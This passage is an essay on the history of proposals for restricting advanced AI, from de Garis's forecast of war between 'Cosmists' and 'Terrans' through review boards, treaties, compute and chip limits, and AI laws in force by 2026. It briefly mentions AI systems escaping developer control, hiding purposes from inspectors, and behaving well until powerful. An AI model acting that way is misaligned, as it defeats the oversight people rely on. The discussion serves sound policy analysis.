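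The Terrans' best argument comes from de Garis's own laboratory work. Evolution can produce a network that performs well without its maker understanding it, and he usually did not try to understand his. He thought evolution was the only practical way to build anything as complicated as an artilect. If so, nobody could predict an artilect's behaviour from its design, and any estimate of the risk would be a guess. Factory tests would not solve this, because a machine of human intelligence might be dangerous during the test. This argument has held up much better than his hardware predictions, although engineers now train AI systems by a different method.

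The Cyborgs hope to become artilects themselves. In the 2001 draft, de Garis imagined a mother who adds a computer the size of a grain of sugar to her newborn's brain. The child still looks human, but only about a trillionth of its thinking is human, and de Garis wrote that the mother has in effect killed her baby.

### From household robots to war

In the 2001 draft, the conflict begins with popular household robots. Millions of families buy them to clean, teach and keep them company, and replace them every few years with better ones. At first people laugh at how badly the robots talk, but as the robots improve, their owners begin to wonder how intelligent the machines will get.

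After that the conflict grows in roughly this order:

1. Political parties form around the question, and opponents sabotage robot companies and assassinate their heads.
2. A machine does something terrible. It might poison a family's drinks, crash the stock market or take over a weapons network.
3. The public demands a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations tries to impose one.
4. Some countries refuse because their economies depend on the industry. The others put an embargo on them, and after more accidents probably every country accepts the ban.
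5. The remaining Cosmists form a secret society and leave the Earth.

De Garis pictured several hundred Cosmists on an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order. They would build artilects in hidden rooms and develop weapons, such as artificial plagues that destroy human brains. If the Terrans found the colony and threatened it, the Cosmists would threaten Earth in return.

The 2008 paper ends differently. By then de Garis thought a world government was likely by the middle of the century. In the paper's scenario, the Terrans seize this government in a coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs everywhere, but both groups have expected this and have an army ready.

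In both versions the Terrans can win only before artilects exist, while their opponents are still human. Afterwards they would face something far more intelligent than themselves, so any Terran who expects war has a reason to start it early. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too and arm themselves, which gives the Terrans another reason to hurry. De Garis compared the Terrans' choice to attacking a dictator now, accepting some deaths, to avoid a larger war once he has more weapons.

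De Garis's forecast is discouraging for supporters of relinquishment. Most of them worried that countries would never agree to a ban. De Garis thought countries would eventually agree to one, but that it would fail because a few hundred determined people could escape it. Enforcing the ban on Earth might also turn democracies into police states if people could build artilects in their basements. If the Terrans won the war, later generations of Cosmists would keep trying until one succeeded.

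De Garis thought merger would also fail to prevent the conflict, because Terrans would see Cyborgs as artilects in disguise and fear them even more, since nobody could tell who was still human. He called it naive to think people could avoid the conflict by all becoming artilects, since that would work only if everyone changed at the same rate.

In 1990 he had thought war might be avoided by sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines and suffer the consequences. Even then, he doubted that the Terrans would allow it, because the artilects could come back. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997), the programmer Hal Finney contrasted this with Moravec's view. Moravec also imagined sending intelligent machines into space, but he expected them to leave the Earth alone for some time.

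### Would the Terrans strike first?

If ten billion people were alive and artilects had a 1% chance of killing them all, the expected number of deaths would be 100 million. A sufficiently ruthless Terran might think that killing five million Cosmists was justified if it removed the risk completely.

The calculation changes if the Cosmists can hit back. If the war kills three billion people, a first strike is expected to save more lives than it takes only if the chance of extermination is above 30%. De Garis also expected the danger to return after a few decades, so the war would only delay it. Some Terrans might strike anyway, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. But leaders who foresaw billions of deaths, as he did, would have a very strong reason to hold back.

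The Cold War, his own comparison, supports this. Before 1949 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. Some prominent people wanted to attack before that changed, but the government did not attack. When countries have struck early, they have usually aimed at equipment. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, killing about a dozen people, because it feared Iraq would use it to make a bomb. Terrans could similarly destroy the factories or computers that artilects required. They would have a motive for mass murder only if the knowledge in people's heads were enough to build artilects, which de Garis assumed when he imagined artilects in basements.

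He is also inconsistent about the size of the two sides. He says the Terrans would kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people, but he also argues that the war will be especially bitter because opinion divides almost evenly. If half of humanity were Cosmist, the Terrans would have to kill billions, including many of their own relatives.

### Audience votes and opinion polls

The evidence for an even split came from his lectures, which he ended by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did.

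These votes were informal. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are unlikely to represent the public, and they had just heard the case from de Garis, who found the prospect magnificent. The votes do show that many people can find the Cosmist position attractive, at least briefly.

Polls of the general public give a very different result. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of American voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence and 16% did not. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and question wording affects answers, but the margins are wide. De Garis's first guess of 10% was probably closer to public opinion than his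 votes were.

The 2025 question also included an answer de Garis had left out, which was to build the machines only if they are safe. He thought nobody could ever know that they were. People who disagree can support AI research now and oppose a particular machine later, without joining either camp.

In the 2001 draft, de Garis predicted that the even split would not last, because fear would bring most people to the Terran side once they really had to choose. This prediction fits the polls better, but his forecast of war then depends on a small minority with terrible weapons.

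### A death toll from three wars

De Garis called the result of the war "gigadeath", meaning billions of deaths. He got the figure by plotting the death tolls of three earlier wars and extending the line to the late 21st century. He put the tolls at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second.

The paper has no formula, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. From 1815 to 1945 the death toll grew by a factor of 50 to 100, or about 3% to 3.6% a year. Another 140 years of growth at the same rate gives 3 to 14 billion deaths in 2085. The upper figure is larger than the world's entire population at its peak, which the United Nations projects will be a little over 10 billion in the 2080s.

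The result also depends heavily on the starting figure for the Napoleonic Wars. Estimates that include civilians run from about 3.5 to 6 million deaths. Starting from 5 million instead of 1 million reduces the forecast to between 0.6 and 2.5 billion.

The choice of wars matters just as much. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed at least 20 million people. If de Garis had included it, his line would have been flat for the half-century up to 1918. The graph also doesn't show that no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His other totals were also loose. In 2001 he put the 20th century's political deaths at about 200 million, and in 2008 he put them at about 300 million.

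Three wars chosen because they were large cannot establish a trend, and even a real trend in the size of the largest wars would not show whether people will fight one over artilects. It is still reasonable to conclude that a major war could kill billions, because nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers. Researchers estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people.

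### A religious apocalypse

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, placed *The Artilect War* among several books, most importantly those of Moravec and Kurzweil, that resemble ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, God will soon defeat the forces of evil and set up a perfect kingdom, where good people will live for ever in glorified bodies. In the modern books, evolution takes God's place. It frees minds from weak and mortal bodies, and its victory is inevitable and good.

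De Garis fits parts of this pattern very well. He called Cosmism a scientist's religion and speculated that the laws of physics might make the rise of artilects inevitable. He also suggested that an earlier artilect might have created our universe.

An essay from the Social Science Research Council finds the biblical sequence of upheaval followed by paradise in current stories about AI. De Garis's story, however, offers humans mainly the upheaval. Ancient believers expected to be saved, and Moravec and Kurzweil hoped to upload their minds, but most people in de Garis's story get nothing, and many of them die so that something else can flourish.

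A resemblance to scripture does not make a prediction false. Geraci recognized this in 2010, when he argued that people should discuss the religious content openly whether or not the predictions were accurate. In *Engineering Prophecies* he went further and noted that prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses. That record is a fair reason to demand good evidence from anyone who predicts one, but it does not replace examining the argument, especially since a real danger of this kind would have no earlier examples.

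### Would people divide into camps?

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warned of a war like the one de Garis predicted, but between ordinary people and genetically altered "posthumans". They argued that posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might therefore kill the posthumans first. To prevent such a war, they wanted a treaty banning human cloning and inheritable genetic changes, so that posthumans would never exist.

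De Garis saw the connection himself. He imagined parents ordering children eight feet tall or with an IQ of 220, and thought society would reject such children as monsters. Annas and his colleagues hoped a genetic treaty would prevent a war, but de Garis forecast that a ban on godlike machines would drive the Cosmists into hiding, where they would arm. The genetic treaty might well be easier to maintain, since few parents would risk prison to have a child their neighbours feared.

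Bostrom answered Annas and his colleagues in *In Defence of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He thought enhancement would produce a continuous range of people, overlapping with the unenhanced, and saw no reason to expect two separate species. He added that the tallest 90% of people could in principle unite to enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't, and a well-organised society could also prevent the enhanced from enslaving the unenhanced.

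This objection works well against the genetic forecast. De Garis would say that it fails for machines, because even a cubic millimetre of artilect would outperform a brain billions of trillions of times, leaving nothing in between human and artilect. But he also expected artificial brains to improve gradually over decades. People could adopt each improvement as it came, and by the time anyone could buy that cubic millimetre, a great many people might be neither plainly human nor plainly artilect.

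Kurzweil, who debated with de Garis in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, was optimistic about the same machines. He expected humans and machines to form one civilisation, which would leave the Terrans no separate species to fight. Conflict would still be possible, because some people would stay out of the merger and might resent those who joined, but a war between two clearly divided sides would be less plausible.

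Goertzel also took the dispute seriously but doubted it would lead to war. He thought a third world war, if there was one, would be about religion, money and national pride. He expected the quarrel over AI to be a huge part of public debate during the century, but to get mixed up with familiar conflicts. The same person might oppose AI because it threatens their job and support it because a rival country has it.

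### The forecast in 2026

Goertzel's version looks closer to the truth so far. The main public arguments about AI concern jobs, children, copyright, electricity and competition with China, as well as human survival. In the United States, technology investors and others have put more than $100 million into a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, and rival groups fund the other side. These groups disagree about regulation and don't divide into Cosmists and Terrans.

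De Garis was right about several things. Conversational machines, once amusing but limited, became much better within a few years, and many users now ask how far this will go. He expected rivalry between the United States and China to push the work forward, and it has. There are also real Cosmists. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that people should accept AI as their successor. Elon Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first.

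Such people are a small minority, even among those who build AI. Companies sell their systems as tools that will serve people. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, yet they continue to build it. In this they resemble de Garis himself more than either of the camps he described. He predicted that billions of people would feel as torn as he did, and that prediction has been more accurate than his forecast of a war.

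Opponents have mostly used petitions, lawsuits and protests, including a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in 2025. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a group that rejects violence. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to enforce a ban with military force comes closest to a Terran first strike, but they want governments to agree on the rules first, and the targets would be data centres.

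Those data centres are also hard to hide, whereas de Garis's Cosmists could work secretly in a few rooms on an asteroid. Governments could therefore stop a project that needs a data centre without hunting down the people who believe in it.

The machines have also come sooner than he expected, and without the molecular robots or the theory of the brain that he thought they would need. The war he forecast requires decades in which machines are intelligent enough to frighten people but not to escape control, so that parties can form and armies can prepare. In 2001 he thought a sudden leap in machine intelligence was unlikely within 50 years. If the leap came early, he wrote, the machines would decide what happened to humanity, and the debate between Cosmists and Terrans would be irrelevant.

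## Boards, treaties and limits on computing, 2004 to 2014

De Garis expected a ban on godlike machines to end in war. During the same years, other people asked whether ordinary institutions, such as review boards and treaties, could control dangerous research. Hughes had proposed international agencies, and Hibbard had suggested one enforceable rule to Yudkowsky. Two of the other detailed proposals came from lawyers who worried about plagues and particle accelerators at least as much as about AI.

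### Review boards

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, proposed a review board in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the proposal, a law would require scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal board on catastrophic risks, which would forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Projects in a listed field would be reviewed even if nobody had shown them to be dangerous.

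To put a price on such risks, Posner valued the survival of the human race at $600 trillion, a figure he considered very conservative. A project with a one in ten million chance each year of causing human extinction would then do $60 million of expected harm a year, which a board could compare with the project's benefits. Physicists can at least argue about the chance for a particle accelerator, but nobody had a good estimate for AI, and the board's verdict would depend almost entirely on that estimate. If the annual chance were one in a thousand, the expected harm would be $600 billion a year, and if it were one in a billion, $600,000.

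Posner did not think AI was urgent. He wrote that dedicated efforts could wait and that people should gather information in the meantime. In 2011 Daley called for a government panel on AGI. Such a panel could have gathered that information, but a panel can't stop a project unless a legislature gives it that power.

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed review boards for AI research, modeled on the institutional review boards that must approve experiments on people at American universities before they begin. Congress required those boards after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. If an AI board found that a project was related to AGI, it could supervise the work, limit its funding, or ban some or all of it. Safety research would be encouraged instead.

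A university can stop a project by refusing permission or money, which is much simpler than sending inspectors or police. But the model barely applies to companies. In 2014 Facebook and researchers at Cornell University published an experiment in which the company altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether their moods would change. Cornell's board did not review the experiment, because Facebook had run it. Companies now build nearly all the leading AI systems, so university boards would miss most of the work that matters. Yampolskiy has since argued that nobody may ever be able to control a superintelligence. If he is right, a complete ban is the only measure on the boards' list that would be enough.

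### Wilson's treaty

Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) proposed a treaty covering bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He thought only bioengineering posed an immediate danger of global catastrophe, but he wanted one treaty for all three because he expected the fields to overlap.

Wilson thought ordinary courts were unsuited to this work, and he cited litigation over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some critics feared that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Two of them sued in the United States, and an appeals court ruled that one of them had shown only "potential adverse consequences" and no credible threat of harm. Wilson objected that claims about a very unlikely catastrophe would nearly always fail this test, however terrible the catastrophe.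 American judges also generally ask whether expert evidence is testable, and nobody can test a claim that an experiment would destroy the world without risking that outcome. The laboratory's own physicists had judged the collider safe.

Under the treaty, a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would decide whether the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was higher than an agreed level. If it did, every member country would have to regulate the technology, or prohibit it until researchers knew more, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern. If nobody could estimate the probability, the body could still require cheap precautions against the worst case. One of Wilson's examples was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controlled weapons.

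He proposed several ways to enforce the experts' decisions:

- Laboratories doing dangerous work would register, give notice of certain activities and open their records to international inspectors.
- Those that broke the safety rules would pay large fines, and governments would pay for damage that resulted from their own poor regulation.
- Countries would limit the number of such laboratories to what their regulators could actually oversee.
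- Scientists would belong to professional bodies, like those for American lawyers, that punish misconduct and require members to report it.
- Special courts with scientifically trained judges would hear disputes and take minority opinions into account.

Member countries could overrule the experts only by a majority or two-thirds vote, so no country would have a veto. This would make the treaty effective once countries had joined, but it would deter the countries whose membership matters most, the United States and China, which would be very reluctant to let a majority of other governments halt their AI research. Wilson cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Its members can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote, but they accepted that rule for a few gases that industry could replace.

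The collider is also an awkward example for Wilson. It began operating in 2008, found the Higgs boson in 2012 and has harmed nobody. A court that had to weigh minority opinions and could demand proof of safety might well have stopped it. Wilson could answer that protection against extinction justifies a delay in physics. But his experts would oversee three large fields, and every false alarm would make it harder to keep governments in the treaty.

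Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, objected to global solutions in general. He argued that national governments answer to their citizens more directly than international bodies do, and that a world government convinced it was saving humanity would be a greater threat than separate nations. This is a good reason to limit an international agency's powers, but a weaker objection to Wilson's experts, who would have no army and whom the member countries could overrule. Having separate nations also makes an arms race possible.

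### Goertzel's nanny and Musk's warning

Ben Goertzel proposed something much closer to the world government that Lerner feared. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity until it's better understood?* (2012), he imagined an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

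The nanny would solve the problem of countries that refuse to join a treaty or secretly break it. But its designers would first have to build a powerful machine whose goals stayed fixed, which is most of what the delay was supposed to give people time to work out. Goertzel could plausibly reply that a machine only a little more intelligent than people is easier to make safe than a superintelligence, but this machine would control the world, and a small mistake in its goals could last for two centuries.

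Goertzel also wanted the nanny to avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Taking control of the world's surveillance systems might be such an action. He presented the nanny as an idea worth considering. His later work was almost the opposite, and in 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, a project to develop AI that no single organisation controls.

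Elon Musk's contribution was much less detailed but far better known. At MIT in October 2014, he called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international, but did not say who should provide it or what they should be able to forbid. In 2017 he told US state governors that a regulator should first learn what companies were doing and then write rules. In 2024 he supported a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, but the state's governor vetoed it.

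### Weaker processors and fewer factories

All these plans would have required someone to judge research or its products. Limits on hardware would have avoided most of this judgment, because a regulator can measure a chip's speed without understanding the program running on it.

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) wanted to stop the production of ever more powerful computers in order to deprive any AI of processing power. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also wanted to make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. He called his solution crude and hoped it might delay human annihilation by a few decades or centuries.

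He thought the matter urgent because of a rough calculation. Ordinary desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, who use well over 0.01% of their brains to do it. A machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop would therefore probably match the whole brain, and engineers could build one soon.

Berglas admitted that slow hardware rarely held AI back, because nobody knew how to write the software. But he thought a few clever insights might solve that problem suddenly. The human genome would fit on a compact disc, and only a small part of it has to do with intelligence. He estimated that the genetic difference that makes humans more intelligent than chimpanzees might be as little as 0.01 megabytes, far less than an ordinary computer program. The estimate leaves out everything a child learns. Modern AI still fits the argument surprisingly well, because the basic program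 for a large language model is short and nearly all the cost is in training it. Limits on computing therefore look more useful now than they did in 2008.

By Berglas's own figures, however, a limit on single processors would not have been enough. If 10,000 desktops equal one brain, anyone who can connect 10,000 desktops has the necessary power. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates that the largest botnets, networks of computers that criminals secretly control, had up to 350,000 machines, equivalent to 35 brains, although slow connections would waste much of that power. This is presumably why Berglas wanted to destroy existing processors too. The world already had about a billion personal computers, and no government could have persuaded people to give them up because of a danger most had never heard of. Berglas later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could effectively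 restrict hardware or prevent AGI.

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, posted in 2012, the essayist Gwern Branwen found a better point of control. He argued that governments could regulate the factories that make the most advanced chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling requires new factories, which cost billions of dollars. Only a few companies can build them, and nobody could build one in secret. Governments could shut these factories down, though he thought terrorists could not.

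One objection is that the countries with chip factories would never all agree, and that China would go ahead alone. The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for hope. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. A leading chip factory is in some ways harder to build than a bomb, because it needs machines and materials from specialised companies in several countries. But a halt to better chips would hurt nearly every industry, while hardly anyone loses money when a country decides not to build a bomb.

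Branwen aimed his argument mainly at brain emulation. Emulation probably needs far more computing power than other kinds of AI, so slower progress in chips would delay it much longer. Anyone who hoped, as Salamon did, that uploaded researchers would arrive first should therefore have opposed the plan.

A freeze on chip design would also not stop a well-funded project from buying more of the existing chips, and better software would keep reducing the number it needed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, one chip could do work that had needed 64 chips four years earlier. A fixed limit on computing would therefore delay progress without stopping it.

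Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, revived the idea in a narrower form, proposing hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train and run neural networks. People could keep their fast phones and scientists their weather models, which would avoid much of the disruption of Berglas's plan. But inspectors would have to find out what large data centres were computing, which is harder than counting factories.

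### Definitions, secret projects and first strikes

Rules on research need to define what they restrict. Goertzel and Joel Pitt pointed out in 2012 that there is no clear boundary between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to draw one had failed. They thought speculative, distant risks were unlikely to lead governments to regulate something so vague and so profitable.

Their objection is a serious problem for the boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet to label photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. A board would surely have classed this as narrow AI and approved it. Yet AlexNet's success persuaded much of the field to adopt the methods that produced today's general systems. Regulators now mostly avoid the question of definition by counting the operations that developers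 use in training. This count is a poor measure of what a system can do, but companies can calculate it before training starts.

The economist James Miller doubted that countries would obey a treaty even if they could agree on a definition. In *Singularity Rising* (2012), he argued that all of them might prefer a world without an AI race, but that each could easily run a secret programme and most would cheat, partly because they expected others to. He saw the same problem among companies. The more developers there are, the more likely each is to take a risk, reasoning that a rival will otherwise take it first.

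Miller suggested that a race to build AGI might cause a nuclear war before anyone had built one. The losing country might think second place so bad that it would attack, even if the retaliation killed most of its people. That would make sense only if its leaders were nearly certain that the rival was about to succeed and that success would be permanent, and they would rarely know so much about a secret programme. They might well try something less drastic. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, perhaps by hacking its computers, and that the threat might deter the attempt.

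How easily a country can cheat depends partly on how long the work takes. If inspectors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a hidden project, a one-year project will escape detection 80% of the time and a ten-year project about 11% of the time. Large projects are also easier to find, because they buy more equipment and employ more people who might talk.

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, questioned the easy comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He thought AI might itself make an agreement easier to enforce, though critics of regulation often pointed to the failures of nuclear control. Early AI systems could search the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs of forbidden work. The treaty inspectors he later proposed could be uploaded people or any other kind of machine, if their builders made them able to report only violations.

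Both countries would have to trust the inspecting machine, however, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Even if they built it together and examined every part, they could miss a hidden purpose, because nobody can yet reliably detect one in a trained AI system. Mass surveillance is also politically difficult. The philosopher Mark Walker thought people would sabotage it unless it protected their privacy, and suggested cameras that would remove people from the images but still show bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data.

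Shulman also thought the danger of AI might be so great that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. Mark Gubrud argued that automation could instead give countries less reason to cooperate by making them more self-reliant. So far, the leading countries have depended on one another for chips, which gives them some bargaining power but has also caused conflict.

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible, as the Soviet satellite of 1957 had done for spaceflight. They warned that AGI might follow soon afterwards, while countries could need much longer to negotiate a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

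ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came close to being such a moment. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021, and after ChatGPT's release legislators expanded the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, 33 months after the release. That was fast for legislation, but over the same period AI systems went from writing passable school essays to earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and no treaty limited how powerful they could become.

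### McGinnis's alternative

Some people thought enforcing a ban was hopeless, so governments should spend money on safety instead. *Accelerating AI*, an essay by a law professor (McGinnis, 2010), made the fullest case. He wrote that a nuclear bomb requires a few known technologies and a large industrial base, whereas researchers could reach AGI by many routes and might work "in a garage". He argued that even a single country would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents, and that if the United States stopped alone, hostile governments would have more reason to continue. He also thought Joy's oath for scientists would fail, because nobody can predict which discoveries will matter.

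McGinnis therefore wanted the American government to fund friendly AI, much as it funds medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. He preferred grants to a prize because nobody could define friendly AI clearly enough to say who had won. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If the friendly systems kept a lead in computing power, they could help protect people from other AI systems. They could also give early warning of dangers from new technologies such as nanotechnology.

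McGinnis's plan has a clear advantage over a law, since wasting some money on a bad idea does less harm than forcing a bad design on everyone. Yudkowsky had feared that kind of law. But his institute wanted the government to leave AI alone, while McGinnis wanted it to fund work on AI.

The best reply is that important AI research is harder to hide than McGinnis thought. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. This argument was debatable in 2010, and AlexNet's two graphics cards would have fitted easily in a garage. It is much more convincing now that the leading systems need huge data centres.

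Grants also restrain only the people who want them. A company that expects to earn billions from a new system can ignore the panel, skip the safeguards and still sell its product. For friendly systems to stay ahead, the government would have to outspend such companies. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and private donors offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems, while the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. Because McGinnis's panels would pay for progress in AI as well as in safety, they might speed up the race. These problems don't justify ending grants for safety research, but a government can also regulate companies.

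### The rules that exist in 2026

AI laws now exist, though most are milder than the reformers of 2004 to 2014 proposed. The table compares two laws in force, one about to take effect, a draft bill and the American controls on chip exports.

| Measure | Who decides | What triggers it | What it requires or restricts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | European Commission | Usually more than 10^25 operations in training | Developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; the Commission can order a model off the market |
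| California's law on frontier AI (2025) | State officials | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue | Developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State officials | Large developers of frontier models | Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
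| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Government and a court | An imminent catastrophic risk | The government could block a model | Court order |
| US chip export controls | Commerce Department | A chip's performance and its destination | Companies need a licence to export | Fines and prison |

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argues that existing initiatives address matters such as consumer safety and privacy but neglect the threat to humanity's existence. That is still true of many AI rules, but not all. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models covers loss of human control, and California's law includes among catastrophic risks a model that escapes its developer's control and, as a result, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Unlike the board Posner proposed, neither would require a company to get permission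 before training a model.

The EU comes closest to Wilson's plan. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a large-scale risk. The panel can't restrict the model, and the Commission's powers apply only to models on the European market. In 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, but it can only publish assessments.

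American companies may face weaker state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that a bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would override some of these laws. Anthropic said the wording was not precise enough and that it would revise it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

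Wilson wanted the developer to rebut a reasonable concern, but the bill would make the government prove that disaster was near. That would protect companies from officials who act on a vague fear. It would also raise the difficulty Wilson saw in the collider case, because judges would have to rule on a kind of disaster that has never happened. If a dangerous model behaved well until it was powerful, as Yudkowsky feared, the government might not get its proof in time.

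The chip controls are the best test of Branwen's idea. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips there. These controls have held back Chinese chipmaking, so governments can exert control through a few suppliers.

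The controls on finished chips have been much easier to evade. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The American government has also changed what it allows. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

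Branwen wanted governments to slow progress everywhere, but the United States imposed its controls to stay ahead of China and has encouraged its own companies to build as fast as they can. The European and American thresholds add duties for developers who use a lot of computing power, but don't limit how much they can use.

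## How the remedies were ranked by 2014

Most people who proposed a ban, a treaty or an implant compared it with only one or two alternatives. Between 2008 and 2014 a few writers compared a much wider range, including safe design. Most of them ranked safe design first, but they disagreed about how much the other remedies could add.

### How many people must cooperate

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for a book that came out in 2008. In it he sorted remedies by how many people have to cooperate:

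- A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses to take part. Giving up a technology usually requires this.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, but it can survive some refusals. Slowing a technology down is usually of this kind.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task, such as speeding up a useful technology.

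He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a good deal of luck, and they look easier than they are because history books leave out the many movements that failed. He preferred local strategies because raising $100 million, though hard, is vastly easier than changing global politics.

A local strategy is no use, however, if one team's success cannot protect everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this depended on what AIs turn out to be capable of, which nobody gets to choose. He described four possibilities:

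| What a hostile AI could do | What Friendly AIs could do | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage, but no global catastrophe | A majority of them could protect people from a few hostile ones | Most developers |
| Serious damage, but no global catastrophe | Even one, with help from human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile ones | One team |
| Wipe out humanity, if it is the first to reach some threshold of ability | The first to reach the threshold could stop hostile ones from doing harm | One team, ahead of all others |
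| Wipe out humanity, even with Friendly AIs defending it | None could stop people from building more AIs | Everyone, permanently |

Laws would help if safety required most developers, but not all, to cooperate. A government could make researchers report how they were making their AIs Friendly, and could penalise those whose AIs caused damage. But if safety required everyone to cooperate permanently, Yudkowsky thought humanity was doomed, because someone would eventually build a fatal AI even if each new AI was unlikely to be fatal. For example, if each new AI had a 5% chance of being fatal, humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving 100.

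He expected sharp jumps in intelligence, so he planned for a world in which the first AI to reach the threshold decides the outcome. He also thought this was the cautious assumption, because a design that stays Friendly through a sudden jump should still work if AI improves slowly, while a plan made for slow improvement could fail disastrously in a jump.

A review of the book, Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), called some of his claims about speed implausible but said the argument needs only an important first-mover advantage. The argument needs more than that. A company can have a valuable lead without being able to stop any rival, but one Friendly AI can protect everyone only if its lead is large enough to stop every later rival.

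Yudkowsky's preferred strategy therefore replaces the political problem of getting cooperation with a very hard technical one. One team has to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard, which a careless team could also do without cooperation.

His case against relinquishment also depends on how many groups could build the machine, since only those groups would have to agree not to. He expected the number to keep growing, and joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The leading systems are expensive enough to keep the number small for now, which makes a ban less hopeless than he thought.

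### The institute's case against a treaty

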